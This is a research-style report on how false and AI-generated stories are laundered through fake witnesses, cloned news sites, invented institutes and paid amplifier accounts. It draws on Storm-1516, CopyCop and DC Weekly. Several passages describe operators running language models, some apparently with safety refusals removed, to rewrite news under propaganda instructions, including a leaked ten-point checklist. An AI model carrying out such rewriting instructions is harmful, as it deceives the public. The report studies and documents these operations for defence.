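# How synthetic content gains authority on its way from fringe accounts to mainstream media

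## What information laundering is and where the idea came from

Information laundering is the passing of false material through a series of intermediaries so that its origin is obscured and it seems to come from a credible source. A story about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, went through the whole process in a week. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account with no earlier posts put up a video of a young woman who said that she had been an intern at Cartier in New York, that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and had her dismissed, and that she had kept the receipt. Two days later a news site in Burkina Faso reported the story with the video as its only evidence, and sites in Ghana and Nigeria followed within hours. More than three dozen Russian outlets ran it on 4 and 5 October, citing *The Nation*, a Nigerian news site. The Russian Embassy in London also posted a link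 to *The Nation* on 5 October, so a story from an anonymous upload now appeared to come from the press. The woman was a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier. Linvill and Warren (2023) reconstructed the sequence in *Infektion's Evolution* and traced it to a Russia-linked campaign that researchers now call Storm-1516.

A handoff is any point at which a person, platform or organisation passes such an item to another. An amplifier is an account or site that carries the item to a larger audience, knowingly or not. The item's authority grows from one handoff to the next. Authority here means the reasons an audience has for believing the source in front of it. Those reasons can be good, such as a newspaper's long record of checking facts, or poor, such as a professional-looking web page. Linvill and Warren distinguish credibility, which a source can manufacture,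 from reliability, which it has to earn, and a launderer exploits the difference.

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or materially altered. The Cartier video apparently was not synthetic, since a real woman performed it for a camera. Further along the chain, a fake Washington news site also ran the story, and the site's description of itself was very probably written by AI. Laundering can therefore happen without AI, and plenty of synthetic content deceives nobody, but problems arise when synthetic content is laundered.

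### The model borrowed from money laundering

Financial investigators divide money laundering into three steps. A criminal gets cash into the financial system, moves it between banks and companies until nobody can connect it with its owner, and then puts it into some asset that yields legitimate-looking income. Meleshevich and Schafer (2018), in *Online Information Laundering*, applied the same three steps to false stories:

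- **Placement** is the initial posting of the false material.
- **Layering** is its spread through accounts and sites that separate it from its origin.
- **Integration** comes when trusted news sources adopt it or real users share it widely.

Meleshevich and Schafer compare a throwaway social media account to a shell company, which is cheap, anonymous and easy to abandon. They compare an account with years of ordinary posts to a shelf company, which a launderer buys because its age makes it look respectable. Their example is "Jenna Abrams", a Twitter persona dating from 2014 that established publications quoted before Twitter linked it, in 2017, to the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-funded troll operation in Saint Petersburg. They also compare smurfing, in which money launderers split a large sum into many small deposits, to spreading one message over hundreds of accounts so that no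 single post stands out. They describe two forms of layering. A propagandist can release material through middlemen who seem to have no tie to him, or he can rely on "cascading citations", in which each outlet cites the one before it and the chain leads back to an unsupported post.

The comparison with money laundering is weaker in one respect, because a story is copied rather than moved and the original usually stays where it was. Every African version of the Cartier story linked to the YouTube video, so any reader could have traced it back to an account with a single post. Layering left that trail intact but gave readers a more respectable source to stop at.

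The term is older than the three stages. Adam Klein, a communications scholar, proposed a theory of information laundering in 2012 to explain how racist groups gained a hearing online. Klein argues in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* that search engines, political blogs and social networks "unwittingly" turn hate speech into an accepted form of web-based knowledge. A user searches for an ordinary term, lands on a hate site made to look educational, and follows its links to worse ones. The site seems more respectable because a search engine listed it. Linvill and Warren read this as an organic process with no strategic actor organising it. That is a little too strong, because the passages of Klein that Korta (2018) quotes in *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies* describe hate groups that fully intend to push their ideas into mainstream discussion. Klein's theory does not, however,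 include anyone directing the intermediaries.

In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Korta, a Wisconsin police intelligence supervisor, placed Klein's four domains of the web (search, news, blogs, social networks) within the three stages and called the result "Information Laundering 2.0". Her model includes "accelerators", such as advertising, bots and echo chambers, and secondary actors who exploit someone else's campaign for ideology or profit. She reserves the word "amplifier" for those secondary actors, a narrower use than the one above. She also counts crafting the message as part of placement, whereas Meleshevich and Schafer begin with posting it. This difference matters for image and text generators, because most of what they do happens before anyone posts anything.

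The strictest version comes from *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), produced by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. Under its definition, material counts as laundered only if intermediaries gradually distort it as well as hide its source. Carrasco Rodríguez lists eight techniques, including deceitful translation, misleading headlines and the "Woozle effect", in which articles keep repeating a fabricated or misleading citation until it looks like evidence. An outlet that shares an item unchanged makes it appear to have more sources, which she calls source magnification, but this does not count as laundering. She applied the model to 32 cases in eight countries and found 570 actors involved. Because she chose only cases in which official Kremlin media took part, the figures describe how such campaigns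 run but cannot show how common laundering is or how much of it is unrelated to Russia.

Her distortion requirement fits translated news stories, but it fits synthetic images poorly because a generated image can pass from an anonymous account to an evening news bulletin unaltered. Only who vouches for it changes. The broader definition, which requires a hidden origin and a borrowed source, covers that case.

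The versions also disagree about when laundering has succeeded. Meleshevich and Schafer count a story as integrated if either trusted news organisations adopt it or real users spread it widely, while Linvill and Warren require both. The Cartier story passed the looser test, with well over 20,000 English-language shares on X alone, but failed the stricter one because mainstream Western media were already debunking it by 5 October. Claims about how often these campaigns work depend heavily on which test is used, which is one reason researchers also use graded measures such as the Breakout Scale.

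### Operation Denver

Soviet intelligence followed the same pattern long before social media. On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with a circulation of about 35,000 that the KGB had helped to set up, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist who blamed AIDS on Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, Maryland. No other outlet picked it up, according to Boghardt's *Operation INFEKTION* (2009). In October 1985 the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the claim and cited the *Patriot* for it. The KGB routinely launched stories abroad so that Soviet media could cite a non-Soviet source. Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, and his wife Lilli then gave the claim a scientific form, and a brochure of their work circulated at the 1986 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare. That October the *Sunday Express* became the first major Western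 outlet to run a story on Segal's thesis, and on 30 March 1987 the CBS Evening News reported the Soviet allegation without criticism or comment, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). Many writers call the campaign INFEKTION, a name that comes from a retired East German officer. In the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, Selvage and Nehring report that the name does not appear in the Bulgarian or East German files, which instead use "Denver", the codename given by the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Their earliest documentary proof of the KGB's campaign is a cable from September 1985, so the KGB's authorship of the 1983 letter remains an inference, though a strong one.

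### Operations, businesses and accidents

Denver and the Cartier story were deliberate attempts to make an audience believe a falsehood by passing it through respectable sources. Other chains look similar from outside but begin with someone trying to make money. In *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, Arjomand lists "fake news profiteers" alongside intelligence services as sources of what he calls dirty information. These profiteers earn money from views, usually through advertising, and do not much care whether readers believe the stories. Korta noted in 2018 that a Facebook user in the United States or Canada was worth three times as much as a user in any other country, which gives content farms anywhere a reason to write for North Americans.

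In an accident, nobody meant to deceive the final audience. The Brazilian broadcaster SBT showed an AI-made image on its programme *Se Liga Brasil* as though it documented real misogyny at a São Paulo petrol station, then admitted a breach of journalistic standards, according to the OECD's *Brazilian TV Airs AI-Generated Fake News Image, Spreads Misinformation* (2026). The newsroom clearly made a mistake, but whether the whole chain was an accident depends on what the image's maker intended, which is often impossible to find out when the image is anonymous.

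These categories describe chains rather than people, because most operations rely largely on people who sincerely believe what they spread. Segal insisted until his death in 1995 that AIDS came from an American laboratory. In *Lessons From Operation "Denver"*, an interview in the MIT Press Reader, the historian Douglas Selvage said that foreign journalists repeated the claim without any prompting, to the KGB's satisfaction. He added that the KGB had itself built on conspiracy theories already circulating in the United States. In the NATO centre's Nordic-Baltic study, the "accidental actors" include *Jyllands-Posten*, one of Denmark's leading daily newspapers. Operations can also involve money. *The Nation* listed the Cartier story among its sponsored content, but readers who arrived from a social media link would not have seen that label.

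Harrell, Master and colleagues (2025), in *Tactics and Techniques of Information Operations*, conclude from this difficulty that intent is too hard to establish, and they include accidental spreaders in a general class of "proxy actors". This is reasonable for tracing a network but works less well for deciding how to respond. Cutting off advertising revenue can ruin a content farm but will have little effect on an intelligence service, and an honest newsroom needs a better checking routine more than punishment or exposure.

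### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The KGB's disinformation unit, Service A, had roughly 80 officers at headquarters in 1985 and another 30 to 40 at the offices of the Novosti press agency. According to Boghardt, they would have drafted the *Patriot* letter in Russian and passed it to translators, some of whom had little exposure to spoken English. The printed letter contained the phrase "virus flu", and Boghardt treats such slips as a typical giveaway of Soviet-bloc work. A language model now drafts and translates in seconds, in dozens of languages, and seldom makes that kind of error. This reduces cost and staff more than it increases volume, because states could already pay for volume. According to Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, the service planted 5,510 stories in the Indian press in 1975 alone. Now a handful of people, or one person with a laptop, can try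 something similar.

Realism has changed more. In 2018 Korta could write that an avatar was easy to tell from a human face, but by 2026 professional broadcasters were airing generated pictures as news. Realistic video also lets a fabricator borrow a well-known person's authority at the start of the chain. Whoever wrote the *Patriot* letter had to pose as an unnamed scientist. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Trump Spreads MedBed Conspiracy Theory* (2025) describes a video, spread on Truth Social in September 2025, that showed Donald and Lara Trump themselves promoting "medbeds", a fictitious miracle treatment.

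None of this supplies an audience. The *Patriot* letter carefully mixed its falsehood with a good deal of accurate detail, but it went almost unnoticed for more than two years until a larger newspaper cited it. Linvill and Warren likewise judge that making the Cartier video was much easier than getting it to spread in a way that looked natural. Someone people already trusted, or at least followed, had to pass it on.

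A serious objection is that AI can fabricate the trusted intermediary too. Linvill and Warren describe creating a seemingly mainstream outlet from nothing as an entirely novel strategy of integration. It is less novel than they suggest, because the KGB had helped to found the *Patriot* for much the same purpose, though the *Patriot* was a real newspaper with real readers and the new outlets need neither presses nor reporters. An invented news site also looks authoritative but has no following, so its articles still have to reach people through accounts and publications that have one.

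### Where a file came from and whether a claim is true

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Content Credentials attach a cryptographically signed copy of that record to the file, while a watermark places a signal in the content itself.

Neither a check for AI nor a record of a file's origin can settle whether the story told about the file is true. In February 2026 the German public broadcaster ZDF recalled its New York correspondent over a report on children's fear of American immigration raids, in which she had used video from the internet. One clip was AI-generated and unlabeled. Another was real but showed a 2022 arrest in Florida, according to eNCA's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). A check for AI would have caught the generated clip but not the old one. A full record with date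 and place could have exposed the old clip too, but only if an editor had compared it with the report.

Even a perfect record would have done little against the Cartier video. It would have correctly shown that a camera had filmed a real woman speaking and that nobody had altered the recording, but what she said was a lie.

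## How fabricated sources are made to look like news outlets and experts

Whoever plants a claim without evidence has to supply a person or institution that seems to have grounds for making it. Since 2023, investigators have documented supposed witnesses speaking to a camera, websites laid out like newspapers, an institute with a list of famous scholars, and newsreaders who do not exist. Each gives the next person who repeats the claim a source to name, even though it proves nothing.

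### The Cartier story from upload to exposure

Linvill and Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, have given the fullest account so far of a single chain, the story of Olena Zelenska's supposed jewellery purchase. The video's makers supported a woman's testimony with a receipt, which they showed just long enough for a viewer to take a clear screenshot. The clip reportedly came from the woman's own Instagram account, but that account was private by the time the story spread, so anyone who looked for her there found a locked page. The public saw only a copy posted on YouTube under the name Marshall Leonard.

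| Date in 2023 | Handoff | What the next audience could see of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | "Marshall Leonard" posts the video on YouTube | A woman describing her own experience, a glimpse of a receipt, an account with no other posts |
| 2 October | NetAfrique, in Burkina Faso, reports the story; at least four more African sites follow, among them *The Nation* in Nigeria | A news article with a link to the video; on *The Nation*'s own pages, a place among sponsored content |
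| 3 October | DC Weekly, a supposed Washington newspaper, runs its version | An article by a "Senior Political Correspondent" |
| 3 October | An X account called Woke Martin pushes *The Nation*'s story in replies to right-leaning influencers | A Nigerian news site's story, from an account with 306 followers, all of them empty |
| 4 October | Large X accounts post the story, including Megatron and Tara Reade, a contributor to the Russian state broadcaster RT | In Megatron's post, the words "The Nation"; in Reade's, a link to another Nigerian site |
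| 4–5 October | More than three dozen Russian outlets report it | *The Nation* as the original source |
| 5 October | The Russian Embassy in London posts a link | An embassy's account and a Nigerian news site |

Few people seem to have gone back to the original YouTube video. Megatron's post drew more than a million views, while the video had only about 58,000 two months later. The gap is very wide, although some people will have watched copies of the clip elsewhere, so the figures do not show exactly how many checked.

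The Woke Martin account had posted nothing before that week, and nearly a dozen of its 39 posts were about this story. It targeted influencers with replies, including Lord Bebo, whose thread on the story the next day drew nearly three quarters of a million views. Linvill and Warren suspect that the replies prompted the thread. The timing fits, though Lord Bebo could have found the story in several other places by then. The Italian news site *Open* exposed the woman in the video on 7 October.

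At least eleven other stories took the same route between August and November 2023, from a video on a newly active account to African or Arabic news sites and then to DC Weekly. Most of the supposed witnesses appeared to be African or Arab, which made them more credible to those sites' readers and made the stories' link to Russia less obvious. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a story that Volodymyr Zelensky secretly owned two yachts worth $75 million appeared in more than 40,000 English-language posts, and JD Vance, then a senator, repeated it when explaining his opposition to further aid for Ukraine. Linvill and Warren counted only about 35 posts for another story, about a murderer who had supposedly fought in Ukraine's Azov unit.

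### A newspaper without reporters

DC Weekly's operators made the site look like an established news outlet. They used a domain that had carried news-related pages before it lapsed in 2018, a logo made from a stock drawing of the Capitol, and a modern page design that anyone can buy. They listed seventeen journalists, none of whom appears to have been real. Jessica Devlin, the "Senior Political Correspondent" credited with the Cartier article, was shown with the face of Judy Batalion, a best-selling author, as was a colleague called Mandy Lewis. Tina Morris, a "tenacious crime reporter", was shown with the face of a male IT professional in Germany. Technical evidence linked the site to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. The site had once shared an internet address with his personal website, and an early registration record gave the owner's name as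 "Mark Dugan".

A fake news outlet also needs articles to look real. By mid-November 2023 DC Weekly had published more than 40,000 stories, nearly all taken from other outlets. For over a year it took about 400 a week from RT, the American right-wing site *The Gateway Pundit*, and a few smaller sources. The operators apparently used a simple automated replacement to swap the original outlet's name for DC Weekly's. As a result, one article identified Jim Hoft, who founded *The Gateway Pundit*, as the founder of DC Weekly.

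On 20 September 2023 the site switched to publishing more than a hundred short articles a day. Their wording appeared nowhere else on the web, but their pictures matched those in Fox News stories from the same day. The operators were evidently giving Fox articles to a language model and publishing the output without reading it. Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the articles still contained part of the model's closing remarks. These remarks included a statement that the text named no news networks, "as per the provided instructions", scores for a story's importance, and notes that the tone was cynical about the American government and favourable to Republicans. In at least one case, the remark was that the model had ignored the request for bias. On the first day, the model followed its instructions by rewriting a report on a 9/11 remembrance ceremony as "Hollow Words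 and Cynical Remembrance". The rewritten articles were there to lend credibility to about a dozen invented stories, which the operators placed among the site's featured articles.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues including Linvill and Warren, examined how adopting AI affected the output and persuasiveness of the propaganda site DC Weekly. Output rose from about 400 articles a week to more than a hundred a day. But the operators changed where they took their stories from at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole rise.

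### Storm-1516 and CopyCop in 2026

DC Weekly was an early member of what researchers now call CopyCop. Some writers use the names CopyCop and Storm-1516 interchangeably, including Apostol (2025) in *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*. *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, a guide from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, separates them more usefully. It describes Storm-1516 as the operation that produces the false stories and CopyCop as the network of websites and social media accounts that spreads them. NewsGuard attributes CopyCop to Dougan and puts his network at about 300 sites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, has found that CopyCop also publishes for other Russian operations.

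The evidence of Russian state backing is strong, but the evidence about who gives the orders is weaker. Microsoft, which named Storm-1516 in 2024, describes it as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, summarises findings from other sources. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think-tank owned by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. The *Washington Post* reported accusations that Yury Khoroshenky, a suspected officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had financed and coordinated Storm-1516 from the start. VIGINUM corroborated his links to the operation but could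 not confirm his direct involvement. Ukrainian intelligence says the unit paid for the servers and the AI tools, according to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. That claim deserves more caution because Ukraine is a party to the war. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. When NewsGuard asked him about Storm-1516 two months later, he said he had never heard of it.

Storm-1516's operators still put witnesses on camera, but the witnesses are no longer always real people. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025), citing NewsGuard's research, dates the move from human performers to AI-generated personas and deepfakes to early 2024. However, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026), the operators film most of their performers in Saint Petersburg and generate faces only in some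 cases. Deepfakes let them impersonate real insiders, which hired performers could not do convincingly. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Storm-1516 the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* describes a video aimed at Marcus Faber, who chaired the German parliament's defence committee. In it, a deepfake of a former defence adviser from Faber's office claimed that Faber was a Russian agent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Russia-linked video from October 2026, probably AI-generated, accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

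The early imitation newspapers had plausible but invented names, such as *Boston Times* and *London Crier*. Huet, Wolf and Maitland found for NewsGuard, in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (2026), that since July 2025 the operators have repeatedly copied real brands instead, which lets them use an existing outlet's reputation. On 26 November 2025, a copy of the British *Daily Express* ran a story that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had badly injured an airport worker while piloting his private plane and had promised him compensation to keep quiet. The page included a video of the supposed victim, "James Okafor", and the byline of a real journalist who writes for a different newspaper, the *Daily Mail*. A manager at the airport told NewsGuard that no such accident had happened and that no James Okafor had ever worked there.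 Posts about the story had 7.8 million views within four days. The operators were still using clones in August 2026, when accounts tied to Storm-1516 spread four falsehoods about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026).

Operators can also make a new site look established by registering an abandoned domain. DFRLab traced two sites in the Armenian campaign, Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia, to domains that had apparently belonged to a news company and a travel company until 2019. New operators registered both in late 2025. Search engines tend to rank older domains higher than new ones, which DFRLab suggests was the motive. The articles on both sites were in fluent Armenian with stray Russian words, and a few Russian stems had correct Armenian endings. DFRLab suspects automated translation but has not confirmed it.

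### How much Storm-1516 produces and how many people see it

The counts differ because researchers count different things. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) reports 77 information campaigns between 2023 and May 2025. Bloomberg identified more than 190 fabricated stories from August 2023 to the spring of 2026, and estimated that the rate in the first quarter of 2026 was twice as high as a year earlier. NewsGuard (2025) counted only false claims about the war in Ukraine and found that the operation overtook RT and Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets for foreign audiences, in 2025.

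The Ukrainian Week gives a much larger number, crediting Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center with recording more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first three months of 2026, or over ten a day. The figure is second-hand, and the magazine may have combined two separate counts. It says that over 40 percent of the narratives in these videos attacked support for Ukraine and about a third concerned elections, but Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's stories and never mentions the thousand videos. The number could still be right if it includes many versions of each story, but without Microsoft's definition of what it counted, the doubling of output is safer to cite.

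Huet and colleagues found that 34 false claims about France and Germany had drawn 274 million views on X since January 2025. DFRLab examined fifteen campaigns against Armenia, whose 475 posts had 149.5 million views and 175,781 likes, replies and other interactions, or roughly one interaction for every 850 views. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these totals do not measure how many people read or believed the stories. English accounted for 91 percent of the Armenia posts, and only two campaigns used Armenian, which suggests that the operators wanted to influence what foreigners thought of Armenia more than how Armenians voted. At least seven accounts in the wider effort against Armenia belonged to a marketing network that Clemson researchers had found promoting Storm-1516 stories, probably for pay, before Hungary's election.

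### What marks a CopyCop article

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, analysed the text of 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites, dated December 2024 to December 2025. For comparison, the publisher of the daily *Ouest-France* provided 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from twelve sources. Several of the researchers work for that publisher, and Storm-1516 had impersonated *Ouest-France* itself.

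The CopyCop articles were vaguer and more opinionated than the press articles, with fewer names and other checkable details. On average, 11 percent of their sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in the press articles. They were also more negative throughout and, by one measure, grew more negative towards the end. Nearly 10 percent of the CopyCop articles shared over half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 percent of the press articles. A page can therefore look exactly like a newspaper's while its text lacks much of what reporting normally produces, such as quotations from people who spoke to the reporter.

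These differences alone would not prove that a machine wrote the articles, since the two collections also differ in purpose and house style. Text left over from the exchange with the model is much better evidence, and the researchers found it in at least one article on 50 of the 84 sites. They counted 115 articles with remarks about the task, 81 with the model's claims to some expertise or identity, and 42 with stray English, which together make up about 9 percent of the collection. These totals are approximate because the researchers used another language model to find the cases and did not check its accuracy against human readers. One article included the model's complete ten-point checklist of what it had done, including rewriting the source in French, removing every mention of other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. DC Weekly's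 rewrites had followed very similar instructions two years earlier.

Several of the measured differences fit the checklist. For example, Icard and colleagues connect the instruction to leave out other media with the shortage of quotations. That link is weaker than the others, because a writer can omit a newspaper's name and still quote the people it interviewed.

The researchers also tried to work out which model the operators had used. Analysts at Insikt Group, part of the security company Recorded Future, had pointed to versions of Meta's Llama 3 running on the operators' own machines, some of them with the safety refusals removed. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which rests on the idea that a language model changes machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They scored each rewrite as

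similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text),

where an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one character. All three Llama models under suspicion changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as the theory predicts. So did Mistral and a model derived from it, which nobody had suspected, and the effect was strongest for Mistral. Of the two remaining models, one showed the reverse and the other no significant difference. This is compatible with Llama 3 but does not single it out. The evidence that some language model produced much of the text is far stronger than the evidence about which one.

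### Institutes and borrowed scholars

A newspaper's name can make a report of an event credible, but a judgement about economics or international politics carries more weight from a scholar. Russian operations set up institutes to supply such judgements before generative AI was available. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations* describes a supposed media centre on Syria whose contributors included an invented writer named Sophie Mangal. The researchers found the centre's articles on 142 other domains, in some cases within days of publication.

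In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very probably run from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute's website gave a street address in Israel and listed experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of 36 sampled articles that the site had linked to its experts came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. For example, the site credited a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, a supposed expert who is really an Australian professor of food chemistry.

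The operators used AI mainly for publicity. They had ChatGPT write social media posts that advertised the institute's articles, and replies that typically invited real Substack users to follow the institute. They also asked it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. According to OpenAI, its models did not write the articles on the site. Copying real research may well have worked better than generating articles, because real research has already been through editors and stands up to a specialist's first glance in a way that generated text might not. The institute's own political material consisted of hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union, and a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favourably. The genuine research around the index made it look like academic work too.

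A few slips remained, such as an article on Germany that referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call the coalition the traffic-light coalition, so a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic language. OpenAI judged the operation's effect so far to be small. Its posts typically had few views, although its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, below the level at which mainstream media pick up a story. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not establish how these people were connected to the operators in Russia, or whether they knew about the operators.

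### Synthetic newsreaders and the trade in views

People with no political aim can use the same techniques. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes 26 channels in English and Russian with names containing words such as "news", "report" and "fact". Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had an AI-generated presenter behind a digital news desk. Most of the stories summarised real events, but the makers mixed in invented ones told in the same tone. On 2 January 2026, a channel called Expert News falsely announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. As with DC Weekly, at least one channel published leftover remarks from a language model, in its case in the video descriptions.

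Together, the channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views, with over a billion of those views on a single channel. These totals cover each channel's whole life, and DFRLab suspects that the network's operators converted some older channels in 2025, so part of the audience may have come for something else.

DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels' owners received any of the money. Still, the choice of subjects suggests a business. Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, moved together to Ukraine, and then in some cases to Iran, following whatever people were watching. Storm-1516, by contrast, kept attacking Macron, Merz and Zelensky. A propagandist can also abandon a website once a more respectable source has repeated its story, while a content farm earns money only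 if viewers keep returning to its channel. All 84 of the CopyCop sites that Icard and colleagues studied have since shut down, whereas 23 of the 26 YouTube channels were still active when DFRLab published its findings.

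## How large accounts and repetition make a claim more believable

An invented newspaper or expert starts with no following, so in the layering stage someone else has to bring the claim to an audience. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much can depend on who does this. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI named the operation Fish Food (*rybar* is Russian for "fisherman") because it supplied text to Rybar's own channels and to other accounts that declared no connection with them.

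### Seven posts from one prompt

At least once, a user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. By X's count, the most-viewed post had over 150,000 views, and it came from an account that had over 600,000 followers in late January 2026. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account that had 827 followers at that time. OpenAI inferred that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the posts.

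That is a reasonable inference, because the texts came from the same model, user and request. But it does not come from a controlled experiment. The six posts had different wording, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so whoever distributed them could have given the best one to the largest account. Follower counts also do not explain the whole gap, since the larger account had roughly 730 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its post had more than 2,600 times as many views. And since a model wrote all seven texts, the comparison cannot show whether human writing would have done better or worse. Testing that would require randomly assigning both human and machine texts to accounts of different sizes.

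View counts can also be manipulated. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes an October Bloomberg investigation, which found that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of fake posts before the American midterm elections. Some of those posts contained AI-fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone inflated the views in the Fish Food case, but X's figures alone cannot rule it out.

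*The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) is consistent with OpenAI's comparison and uses a larger sample. It covers 556 posts from December 2022 to September 2023 that contained AI-made images or video. Accounts with a blue tick, which anyone can buy, had median views 744 percent higher than accounts without one. Dividing each post's views by the account's followers shrank the gap to 20 percent, so most of the tick's apparent advantage came from having more followers. The sample came from X's fact-checking programme, so it leaves out posts that no user wrote a note about, probably including many of the least-seen ones.

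Some content spread far beyond the followers of the account that posted it. An AI-generated picture of the video game character Princess Peach playing golf had 9.1 million views, and its ratio of views to followers was 5,687 times the median. But 64 percent of the posts that spread this widely were non-political, and many were jokes. An operator spreading a dull accusation against a politician has a greater need for an account that already has an audience.

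OpenAI also found that four Telegram channels had posted comments from the same batch of texts, and that two of the four posts quoted the other two. A reader would have seen one channel agreeing with another, although a single user had requested both comments.

### Hired voices in Hungary

Some amplifiers work for money. *Hungary for more* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes how Storm-1516, the operation behind the Cartier story, targeted Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election by attacking Péter Magyar, who later defeated the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. The operation used invented news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa.

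*Orbán's loss won't stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they're beatable* (Defense One, 2026) reports that researchers identified eleven false narratives, including one that Magyar had used a humanitarian trip to Ukraine as cover for diverting $16.7 million in European aid. Several received thousands of reposts. The researchers also found 36 TikTok accounts, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that had posted ordinary marketing material and nothing from Storm-1516 before January 2026, then switched to political posts that matched Russian narratives. Meleshevich and Schafer's "shelf company" accounts were useful because they looked old and respectable, but the TikTok accounts also had followers who had signed up for other content.

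Besides reach, influencers give an operation access to followers who often share an outlook and trust the person they follow. An operator can therefore choose a community already inclined to believe a particular story. Linvill, one of the two Clemson researchers interviewed in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), compares this to the way marketing companies use influencers.

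According to Meduza, an account called Johnny Midnight has spread more of Storm-1516's stories than any other account on X. It has more than 630,000 followers and has published almost 60 of the operation's stories. Nobody has publicly identified its owner. X banned the account after Bloomberg's reporters asked about it, then restored it a week later without comment.

Operators can share such accounts. The Fish Food user also wrote promotional posts for REST Media, an anonymous news site that researchers have linked to Rybar. According to *Disinformation update*, from the newsletter gnidaproject, REST Media had long relied on Storm-1516's distribution network for promotion. Closing a fake outlet therefore leaves its most valuable asset, the accounts with an audience, available to promote others.

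The Hungarian campaign also shows the limits of paying accounts to spread a claim. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) concluded that the Russian operations had limited reach compared with disinformation from domestic actors. Claims that stay on the fringes in other European countries often enter the mainstream in Hungary through Orbán's party, Fidesz, and the organisations and media it controls or influences. A foreign operator with 36 marketing accounts was a small participant in a country where the governing party could bring such claims into the mainstream itself. The false stories clearly did not decide the election, which Magyar won, but they may still have affected the vote, since nobody knows how it would have gone without them.

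### People who believe the story

Operators pay some accounts to start spreading a story in the hope that unpaid accounts will continue. According to Linvill, they aim the story at communities that want it to be true and will probably pass it on. Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues write in *Still marching on(line)* that the accounts that first spread Storm-1516's stories were pro-Russian influencers, anonymous "news" accounts, and parody or fan accounts. Someone who follows a fan account for jokes may not notice when it starts passing on accusations.

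It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone was paid to spread a claim or believes it. Murray and colleagues say only that the influencers were probably paid. OpenAI could not determine how the Fish Food texts reached the accounts that posted them, and some of those accounts also posted material that its models had not written. An account's owner could have taken money, copied a comment from a shared channel, or agreed with it.

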